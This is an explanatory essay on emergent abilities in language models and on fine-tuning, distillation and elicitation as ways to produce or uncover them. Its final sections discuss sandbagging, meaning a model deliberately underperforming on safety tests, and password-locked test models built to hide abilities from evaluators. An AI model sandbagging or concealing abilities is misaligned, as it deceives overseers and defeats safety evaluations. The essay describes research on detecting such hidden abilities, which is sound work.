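# Fine-tuning and the discovery of AI abilities nobody specified in advance

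## What emergent abilities and training targets are

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. In the process they pick up abilities their developers did not set out to give them, such as adding numbers or writing computer code, and researchers call some of these abilities emergent. Developers can also give a model an ability on purpose, through a shorter second round of training called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can often teach a small model to do what only a large one did before, provided somebody already knows what the ability is. It is harder to say what a developer or an outside evaluator can do about abilities that nobody has yet described.

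Programming is a well-documented example. OpenAI did not explicitly train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to write code. But Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that in early experiments the model could write simple Python programs from docstrings, the short plain-English descriptions that programmers put at the head of a function. OpenAI then made this ability a training target. Its researchers wrote HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, each with automatic checks that run the model's program to see whether it works. They also trained GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public repositories and named the result Codex. With one attempt per problem, a Codex model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) solved 28.8 percent of the problems, and one with 300 million solved 13.2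 percent. GPT models without the extra training solved almost none.

Somebody typed docstrings into GPT-3 and looked at the output, which led to a far smaller model that programmed better than GPT-3. Automatic programming was an old goal of computer science, so OpenAI might have trained a model to program even without that discovery. When an ability has no name and no research field, developers have no such independent reason to train a model for it.

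### How training produces an ability

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. Throughout pretraining, a language model's task is to predict text. Its average error is called the pretraining loss, and models with a lower loss are generally more capable. The task doesn't explicitly include learning arithmetic or Python, so if the model becomes able to add, that is because adding helps it predict some of the text.

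Fine-tuning continues a model's training with a narrower focus. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs paired with the desired outputs, and training makes those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, which are scored by human preference or by an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Training then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more frequent. A third method, distillation, uses the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model as the examples. Distillation can be very cheap. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. But it needs a stronger model to learn from, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it cannot directly improve the best models.

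All these methods need a target behaviour, meaning the behaviour that the examples or rewards are there to produce. Every adjustment to the parameters follows from a number that measures how good or bad an output was, and calculating that number requires some idea of a good output. This idea doesn't have to come from human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports results without them that match or exceed those from human supervision on a range of tasks, and an earlier method relied on logical consistency alone. But the researchers still choose the tasks, and a scoring function replaces the labels. A very broad reward, such as general human approval, loosens the requirement, since a model may acquire skills that nobody listed while learning to gain approval. Somebody still has to find those skills.

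Few-shot prompting can also get new behaviour out of a model, without changing the model. The user puts a few worked examples into the prompt and then adds a new case. Most of the early evidence on emergent abilities comes from this technique. It too requires someone who knows the task well enough to write the examples.

### Eliciting and teaching

When a fine-tuned model does something it did not do before, the training may either have taught it a new ability or brought out a latent one, which the model already had but did not show under ordinary prompts. Researchers call bringing out a latent ability elicitation, and the term also covers prompting that has the same effect.

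The difference matters for safety, because people with little data and little computing power may be able to elicit a dangerous ability that they could never have taught. It is also hard to see. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, since the model fails in both cases, and that scores can rise with more training in both cases too. They propose to measure how much information the training had to put into the model. For each training example, one records the model's error just before it trains on that example, and subtracts the average error that the finished model makes on new examples of the same kind. The sum of these differences is the excess description length:

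$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on question $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model after the previous example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average error on new examples. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model starts by guessing among four options, an error of 2 bits per question, and finishes at 0.2 bits. If the error drops all at once after ten examples, the sum is about 18 bits. If it falls steadily over ten thousand examples, the sum is about 9,000 bits. The small sum suggests that most of the ability was already there, and the large one suggests that the training had to supply it. Calculating either sum requires a set of questions and correct answers, so the measure presupposes a target, as the training does.

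Codex's fine-tuning looks more like teaching. Chen and colleagues expected that starting from GPT-3's knowledge of language would help. To their surprise, it only made training converge faster and did not improve the results, perhaps because the code dataset was so large.

### The 2022 definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in the smaller models' results. Researchers have since argued over this definition. On a graph of performance against scale, the line stays flat at the level of guessing and then turns sharply upward. Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, which OpenAI trained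 in several sizes, got under 1 percent of these problems right in every version below 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion, and 80 percent at 175 billion.

Experts have misread the flat part of such a curve. Given one worked example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture was the cause and suggested a different design. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance without that change. They also warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, because better training data can lower it.

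Wei answers critics of the 2022 paper in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He notes that the people who train a model do not specify its emergent abilities, since they train it only to predict the next word. He adds that nobody knows all the abilities that have emerged, because nobody has tested every possible task.

"[O]nce an ability is discovered", Wei and colleagues write in the 2022 paper, further research may make it possible in smaller models. Their example is carrying out a new task from a written instruction. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions at first helped only models of 68 billion parameters or more, and it made models of 8 billion or fewer worse. Shortly afterwards, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then combined fine-tuning with human feedback to produce a 1.3-billion-parameter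 model that human raters scored above much larger ones. Other researchers have since fine-tuned weaker models to forecast when an ability will emerge, but they too must first identify the task.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model must produce an answer of $L$ tokens (the small units of text that models handle) and gets each token right with probability $p$, its score on a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer is roughly $p^L$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score for a five-token answer rises from 3 percent to 17 to 59, so a steady improvement in the underlying skill looks like a sudden jump on a graph.

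They tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of giving credit only for perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. They then examined the emergent abilities others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 percent of the claims relied on just two all-or-nothing measures. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable measure.

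Wei and colleagues had already raised part of this objection when they warned that strict scoring can hide gradual progress. Wei replied that people often care about the strict score, since an arithmetic answer is either right or wrong, and that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict the strict score. He also said that on at least one task, the performance curve still bent sharply under a smooth measure.

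Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same body of text, and plotted performance on twelve tests against pretraining loss instead of size. On eight tests, performance rose steadily from the start. On the other four, which were examination questions and mathematical word problems, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. They repeated the analysis with continuous measures for the two examination tests, and the turning point remained. One of these measures, the Brier score, improved earlier, but not beyond the score a model would get by rating all four options as equally likely. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one absent in models with higher pretraining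 loss and present in models with lower loss. The figure of 2.2 holds only for their text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

Both sides can be right about different tasks, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that emergent abilities are impossible. Later evidence has not settled the question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work that attributes the jumps to chance differences between training runs, which split models into a group that succeeds and a group that fails. It also describes a study in which Sun and Wang statistically analyzed two sets of public results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested.

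The dispute matters less, however, to someone who has to find out what a model can do. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every published case, smoothness makes an ability easier to forecast only once somebody has thought to measure it. To draw their smooth curve for addition, they first had to think of asking a language model to add, and they needed sums with correct answers. Pretraining loss is the one smooth curve that doesn't require someone to choose which abilities to test, but it averages over all the text. Ganguli and colleagues compare it to a seasonal average, which is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. They explicitly include tasks that nobody measures in their argument, and suggest that a model's creators and users may be unaware of most of what it can do.

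### Unplanned and unforeseen

Some of the confusion arises because researchers use the word "emergent" in different senses. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some studies apply it to any ability for which a model had no explicit training, such as legal reasoning, without comparing small models with large ones. In that sense, whether an ability is emergent depends on what the trainers planned, while under the 2022 definition it depends on what the people testing models could have foreseen from earlier results.

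An ability that developers did not plan may still be easy to test for. Nobody planned for GPT-3 to do three-digit addition, but once researchers had a test for it, they could measure how well any later model added. A developer may also deliberately train a behaviour into a model and tell no one, so that it surprises an outside evaluator. A model fine-tuned for a narrow purpose can still have broader abilities. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but Ganguli and colleagues report that players could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs. An evaluator who considers only what the developer trained for will miss such abilities. Abilities are hardest to find when no developer planned them and no evaluator has thought to test for them.

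### Three states of knowledge

An evaluator's options depend on how much they already know. "Behaviour" here covers both capability, which is what a model can do, and propensity, which is how often it does so unprompted.

When an evaluator knows which behaviour to look for, they can describe it, write examples of it and score it, as OpenAI could with programming once it had HumanEval. The evaluator can then use fine-tuning to produce the behaviour in a weaker model, or to check whether a stronger model is capable of it but doesn't normally show it.

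Sometimes the evaluator suspects a behaviour but does not know its trigger, the kind of prompt or situation in which it appears. For example, language models can reproduce passages of their training data, and larger models are more prone to memorise them. An evaluator who suspects that a model has memorised private records can recognise one on sight, and so can score outputs, but does not know which prompt will produce one. A thousand harmless answers do not show that no such prompt exists.

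Sometimes nobody has named the behaviour, so there are no examples to train on and no rule for scoring an output. An evaluator might see evidence of the behaviour without recognising it. GPT-3's ability to program was in this state until somebody tried prompting it with a docstring. A little over a year later, the ability had a name, a test with 164 problems and a family of models trained to do it better.

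## Training a weaker model for an ability already named

Codex showed that fine-tuning can give a small model an ability that somebody first noticed in a large one. It did not establish how weak a model can be before fine-tuning stops helping, or how much training data a weaker model needs to make up the difference. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) measured both to help forecast what future models can do. If all of a developer's models perform at chance on a task, fine-tuning them on it might show how much better a future model must be to do the task from a few-shot prompt alone.

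### The emergence law

Snell and colleagues worked with OpenLLaMA, a series of openly available language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its makers also published checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. An early checkpoint can serve as a weak model and a late one as a stronger model. Like Du and colleagues, Snell's group ranked models by pretraining loss instead of size. Checkpoints with different sizes but equal loss did about equally well on a test, both when prompted and after fine-tuning.

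They chose four tests: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). When prompted, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or very near chance on all four, while the two larger models rose above chance before their pretraining ended. The researchers could therefore make a forecast from the small model alone, then check it against the larger two.

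For each test they took between six and nine checkpoints of the small model. They fine-tuned each one on the full set of training examples and on ever smaller fractions of it, drawing every fraction twice to even out luck. The more examples they used, the weaker the checkpoint that could rise above chance. For a given number of examples, they described the results with a line that is flat and then bends upward:

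$$\mathrm{Perf} = A\cdot\max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

$L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the score at chance, and $A$ sets how steeply the score climbs once the ability appears. $E$ is the emergence point, the loss at which the climb begins. As long as $L$ is higher than $E$, the middle term is zero and the score stays at $B$. The loss is in nats, a unit of information like the bit (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A second formula describes how the emergence point moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

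$$E(D) = k\cdot\log(D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Snell and colleagues call this an emergence law. They fitted $A$, $B$, $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ together to all the fine-tuning results, giving more weight to the small fractions, which are closest to prompting. For the forecast, they set $D$ to the number of worked examples in a few-shot prompt, between five and seven.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let $k = 0.05$, $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 1.7$, and use natural logarithms. With 6 examples the emergence point is 1.7 + 0.05 × 1.79, or about 1.79. With 1,000 examples it is 1.7 + 0.05 × 6.91, or about 2.05. A model with a loss of 2.0 is therefore at chance when prompted and above chance after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. It needs about 400 examples to reach the bend in the line. Because of the logarithm, the number of examples needed rises quickly for weaker models, and one with a loss of 2.5 would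 need nearly nine million. A forecaster measures the emergence point for a few hundred examples, a thousand and several thousand, then extends the curve down to 6 examples to find the loss that a future model must reach, which here is 1.79.

The forecasts had the following results on the four real tests. The last column shows how far ahead the method worked, measured as the computing power needed to train the first model that showed the ability divided by that needed to train the best model in the forecast.

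| Test | Forecast emergence point (nats) | Observed emergence point (nats) | Computing power ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if it fell within 0.1 nats of the observed point, and all four did. For comparison, 0.1 nats is roughly the gap between the 13-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. The error margins were less trustworthy than the forecasts. On MMLU and CoLA, the observed point lay outside the 90 percent interval. On CoLA, weaker models than the interval allowed for could already do the task, which is the direction of error that matters more to someone watching for a dangerous ability.

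The method also needs a lot of data. With only one of the two random draws for CommonsenseQA, the forecast missed by 1.56 nats, though with only the other it missed by 0.04. Without the three smallest fractions, the error on CoLA rose from 0.06 to 1.5. Even at its best, the method forecasts only four times the computing power ahead. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which reached a thousand times ahead, but only for abilities that smaller models already showed to some degree.

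### A forecast for programming

The four tests were easy by the standards of 2024, so Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16 percent of them when prompted. Fine-tuning on APPS training problems shifted the emergence point as it had on the earlier tests. The researchers extended the curve and estimated that the ability would appear about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model. If the Llama 2 trend held, that would correspond to a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A different statistical method widened the range to between 225 and 830 billion.

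They could not check this forecast, because it concerns a larger Llama 2 trained on the same text. Meta had reportedly not chosen that text with programming in mind, and a model trained on more code would probably reach the emergence point at a smaller size. The forecast therefore applies only to models built the same way. The group saw the same dependence in OpenLLaMA. Its second version, trained on a different mix of text, rose above chance on MMLU earlier than the first, and their method predicted that order correctly from the small checkpoints. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) took the idea further by pretraining 36 tiny models, of 1 to 165 million parameters, on text in simplified language. Without any fine-tuning, these models matched ordinary ones six times their size on tasks in the same simplified language.

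Nobody has fully explained why fine-tuning moves the emergence point. In Snell and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, the point did not move when they added worked examples to the prompt or used prefix tuning, which trains a kind of artificial prompt and leaves the model's parameters alone. Restricted fine-tuning that made only the simplest possible adjustment to each block of parameters moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. Some change to the parameters therefore seems necessary, though a small one may be enough. Snell and colleagues don't settle whether the training brings out a latent ability or speeds up the formation of a new one. They also warn that the approach may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent.

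### How reasoning habits arose and spread

A benchmark specifies the right answers but not how to reach them. In 2025, researchers found that one model's way of working can also pass to another. The best-known case began with habits nobody had asked for.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 671-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. They gave it no examples of good reasoning. For each question the model wrote sixteen answers, and each earned a reward $r_i$ for a correct result in the required format. Training then compared every answer with the rest of its group:

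$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose only correctness counts, and four of the sixteen answers are right and get 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more probable, including any habit of checking or rethinking they contain. If all sixteen answers are wrong, they all score the same, so training has nothing to strengthen.

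The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. During training, its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its results and tried alternatives. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. These habits may not have been entirely new to the model, since its pretraining text included many worked solutions and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the training on an older 7-billion-parameter model that came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The older model reached 22.3 percent on the same exam, compared with 7.9 percent for a version with ordinary instruction training.

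DeepSeek then passed the habits on by distillation. Further training made the reasoning more readable and produced DeepSeek-R1, which the company used to generate 800,000 examples. It fine-tuned six smaller models on them, with no reinforcement learning. To see whether small models could do as well without distillation, the researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024, while a distilled model of the same size and family scored 72.6 percent. *Scale or Reason?*, a 2025 comparison of ways to train reasoning models, cites a similar experiment by the French company Mistral in which the gap was smaller. The distilled model averaged 60.7, and the one trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.9.

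Far fewer examples can be enough. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, collected 920 old AIME problems and had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each one once. They kept all the solutions, including the roughly 15 percent with wrong answers, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on them. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.8 to 61.2 percent. Other groups had trained three models from the same starting point by reinforcement learning, using between 8,000 and 57,000 problems. The best of these scored 50.6 percent.

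### Priming one model with another's habits

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) ask why reinforcement learning works much better on some small models than on others. They trained two models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and received identical training, but Qwen ended at about 60 percent and Llama at about 30.

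The researchers chose four habits that skilled human problem solvers use, and looked for them in the models' outputs:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that is failing
- subgoal setting, or breaking a problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

A language model counted how often each of the four habits appeared. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its progress coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. This suggested that Llama improved less because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what already occurs in successful answers, and Llama rarely produced the useful habits.

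To test this, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama by fine-tuning it briefly before the reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Countdown solutions for the priming, following instructions about which habits to include. After priming with solutions that included backtracking, Llama improved at least as much as Qwen. When it was primed instead with empty reasoning or with meaningless filler as long as the real solutions, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 percent, so longer answers alone did not explain the gain.

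Priming with solutions that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as priming with correct ones. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model kept the habits that helped it earn reward and dropped others. When Claude's examples contained all four habits, verification and backtracking grew stronger while the other two faded.

Countdown is a narrow game, so the researchers tried to give Llama the habits through more varied text. They used a language model to search a collection of mathematical web pages for the four habits, which were rare even there. They had the model rewrite the matching pages as questions with reasoning and answers, and made a control set from pages that showed few of the habits. Each set held 8.3 million tokens. Llama again caught up with Qwen under reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the first set, but made only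 limited progress after pretraining on the control set. The evidence that these habits caused the improvement is strong for Countdown, the only test used, but weaker for other kinds of task, where the researchers expect different habits to matter.

### Imitating the form of an ability

A fine-tuned model may learn to write like a good reasoner without reasoning any better. Priming works even with wrong solutions, which is one reason to suspect this. Lippmann and Yang (2025) found something similar without the reinforcement learning stage in *Style over Substance*. Models distilled from examples with a certain style of reasoning did comparably well even when some of the stylistic patterns led to incorrect answers. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues argue that small models fine-tuned on mathematics mostly learn the expected format. Their study grew out of a concern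 that small changes to a problem can undo the improvement.

Hu, Lu and colleagues tried to separate style from substance by blocking their distilled model from producing words it had picked up from DeepSeek-R1, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 61.2 to 50.3 percent, a loss of about a quarter of its gain over the original model. The rest of the gain did not depend on those words. But the block did not remove the habits behind them. The model sometimes switched to Chinese to express the same second thoughts, and by a judge model's count it still changed approach or questioned its own work several times per answer. The experiment therefore rules out only the crudest kind of imitation, in which the student copies a few words that don't help it solve problems.

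People take longer over harder problems, and DeepSeek-R1 writes more reasoning for them. In a later study, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the length of a model's reasoning follows human response times. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. Its six distilled students averaged 0.34, down from 0.53 before distillation. They also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as before. The researchers conclude that the students had copied the length of the teacher's reasoning without learning when longer reasoning is useful.

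Yet the students in that study became more accurate. Their average accuracy rose from 85.7 to 90.0 percent, and their accuracy on logical syllogisms rose from 83.9 to 96.4 percent. Human response time is an indirect measure, and a model can allocate its effort oddly and still reach the right answer. The distilled model of Hu, Lu and colleagues did adjust its effort to large differences in difficulty, writing about 14,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 and about 4,200 on an easier mathematics test. Distillation seems to have improved these models' results while passing on only part of the teacher's judgement about effort.

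An apparent improvement in reasoning can also be a change of mode. Some models have a thinking mode, which users can switch on or off, in which they write out long reasoning before answering. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) examines a method in which a model, the student, learns from a teacher, a copy of itself that has extra information. When the teacher had thinking switched on, the student improved even in tests with thinking switched off. But its answers often contained a stray end-of-thinking marker, a sign that it had started thinking anyway. One model without a thinking mode gained 3.6 points when taught by a copy of itself and 13.8 points when taught by a related thinking model. Most of the improvement came from students picking up the thinking mode, and they had not become much better at answering directly.

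There is also evidence that fine-tuning changes models internally. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* compares the internal activity of Qwen models and their fine-tuned variants, and identifies patterns associated with self-reflection and checking calculations. Some patterns were unique to the distilled models, and the researchers could use them to make a model think longer or more incisively. A change in wording alone would not obviously produce such patterns, but they do not prove that the model reasons well.

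Whether a student model learns the ability or only the form depends partly on whether it can follow the examples. A model that cannot continue a solution from the middle can learn little from it except its style. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that a developer can run before training, in which a small model is shown the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of a correct solution and left to finish it. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer in 71.0 percent of attempts, and one with 4 billion in 91.9 percent. On the solutions that gave the smallest model the most trouble, its success rate was only 48 percent.

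*The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that a small model can end up worse at mathematics when trained on polished answers from a stronger model than when trained on answers it wrote itself, apparently because the stronger model's style is harder to learn. So when an evaluator fine-tunes a weak model and sees no improvement, the model may be unable to learn the ability, or the examples may have been a poor fit.

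### Where the targets came from

All these experiments started from something people had already noticed. Snell and colleagues picked four tests on which they knew larger models would succeed, and they needed training examples for each to fit a curve. Even their programming forecast, which concerned an ability that no Llama 2 model had shown, relied on a benchmark with thousands of problems and known solutions.

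Gandhi and colleagues chose four habits that skilled people use to solve problems, partly because these are easy to recognise, and then found that Qwen already showed them. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete. Their automatic counter detected only those four. If Qwen had also used a fifth habit that left no obvious trace in its wording, neither the counts nor the priming examples would have included it.

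DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes closest to an exception. Its developers rewarded correct answers, and the model developed habits they had not specified, which they discovered by reading transcripts and counting words such as "wait". The 920 solutions that Hu, Lu and colleagues used also contained habits that the group described only later, when it compared the models' outputs. A developer can copy a habit by distillation without having a name for it, but needs a task and a model that already does the task well.

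Models can do some of the naming. In *Metacognitive Reuse* (2025), one model reads solutions and writes short descriptions of recurring steps. A second model solves problems with those descriptions in its prompt, and a student model fine-tuned on its solutions then uses the same steps without needing the descriptions. People no longer have to list the steps, but they still choose the problems, and a step that never appears in the solutions to those problems will not get a description.

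None of these studies tested whether fine-tuning would find an ability that the researchers had hidden. Their success rates show how well training works toward a chosen target, but not how often it would turn up an ability nobody was looking for.

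## Testing whether an ability is already in the model

When fine-tuning raises a model's score on a task, an evaluator still has to work out whether the model could already do the task. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers a working definition, under which a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do the task well. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, it may ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French-English dictionary. If such a prompt exists but the evaluator doesn't know it, the ability is hidden from that evaluator.

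Even many failed prompts can't show that a model lacks an ability, because the next prompt might work, and one success is enough to show that the ability is present.

The easiest check is to let the model try many times. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, treat a behaviour as already within a model's reach if the model can produce it in a realistic number of attempts. Suppose a model solves a programming problem once in 500 tries on average. A single try will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 tries have about an 86 percent chance of including at least one success. The check works only where a lucky guess is unlikely, so it suits programming problems better than four-option questions. It can also miss behaviours that depend on a long chain of improbable steps, because the model might not complete the chain in a realistic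 number of tries.

A model may also fail for reasons that more tries won't overcome. One is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Researchers worry that a model might sandbag during a safety test, or that a developer might train it to. Greenblatt and colleagues compare the second possibility to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions.

### Models with a locked ability

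Researchers know of only a few natural cases in which testers failed to bring out an ability that a model had, too few for a systematic comparison of methods. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built artificial ones, which they call password-locked models. These are test models: researchers deliberately train them to have a known hidden behaviour, so that they can score other people's attempts to find it. (The usual term in the field is "model organisms".)

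To make one, the group took a capable model and, for most tasks, trained it further to get a strong version. They also trained a weaker model to attempt the same task. Then they fine-tuned the capable model to give the strong version's answer when a prompt contained the password, and the weaker model's answer when the password was missing or wrong. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Four-fifths of the prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so the model had to learn that particular sentence rather than react to any odd text.

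Anyone without the password sees only the weak performance. The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without using the password, on four main tasks:

- writing programs, with 3,837 problems that GPT-4 could solve
- mathematics, with 12,500 problems from a collection called MATH
- criticising code, which meant explaining what was wrong with each of 3,726 faulty programs
- MMLU, with 15,439 multiple-choice questions

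The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. On all the tasks except MMLU, the weaker model they imitated had 1 billion.

### Recovery from a few demonstrations

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the locked performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because MMLU's one-letter answers contain less information than whole programs and are easier to memorise. The MMLU prompts also included a worked example with the right answer, but the locked model had learned to answer badly despite it, so an evaluator relying on that prompt would have underestimated the model.

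The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model for these tasks, the models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own locked performance, and adding more of the same answers did not close the gap. In code criticism, the reference critiques were good, but the model never reached its locked level by training on them, probably because it could not imitate them well. It came very close when the researchers used critiques from the strong version of the same model.

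Poor demonstrations can therefore make a capable model look safe. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, including cyberattack skills, after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that a low score after such training is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. This problem will grow as models become more capable than the people who write the demonstrations.

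### When answers can only be scored

An evaluator who cannot write a good answer may still recognise one, for example by running a program to see if it works. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with several forms of reinforcement learning. In the simplest, the locked model attempted 640 problems without the password. The researchers kept 64 of its best answers, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the cycle fifty times. Both this method and one that trains on pairs of better and worse answers recovered most of the locked performance in programming and code criticism.

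Reinforcement learning worked less well on mathematics. The locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that was so weak at mathematics that correct answers rarely appeared, so the training had little to reinforce. Models locked to produce random text produced nothing useful to reinforce. Fine-tuning first on a few demonstrations of middling quality and then switching to reinforcement learning often helped.

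Li and Liu give a formula that explains this dependence on the starting point. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the training rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. For two possible answers $a$ and $b$, the best trade-off satisfies

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is an answer's probability before training, $q$ its probability afterwards, $R$ its reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model has only two possible answers, and the right one starts out 1,000 times less likely than the wrong one but earns 1 point more reward. The right answer becomes the more likely one once $1/\beta$ exceeds the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is about 6.9. With $\beta$ at 0.2 the model gives the right answer about 13 percent of the time, and with $\beta$ at 0.1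 about 96 percent. On a graph this would look like a new ability appearing, although the training only changed how often the model gave an answer it could already give.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs but leaves its parameters alone. The tests used password-locked models and a sturdier kind built with circuit-breaking, a training technique that makes a model scramble its internal activity when it would otherwise show the hidden ability.

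On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the more robust models. Combining methods tended to work better than using one alone. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning to anyone with enough access to a model to do it. The success of prompting may not carry over to a model whose abilities someone has hidden more carefully. Greenblatt and colleagues say that they made no special effort to protect their locks against clever prompts.

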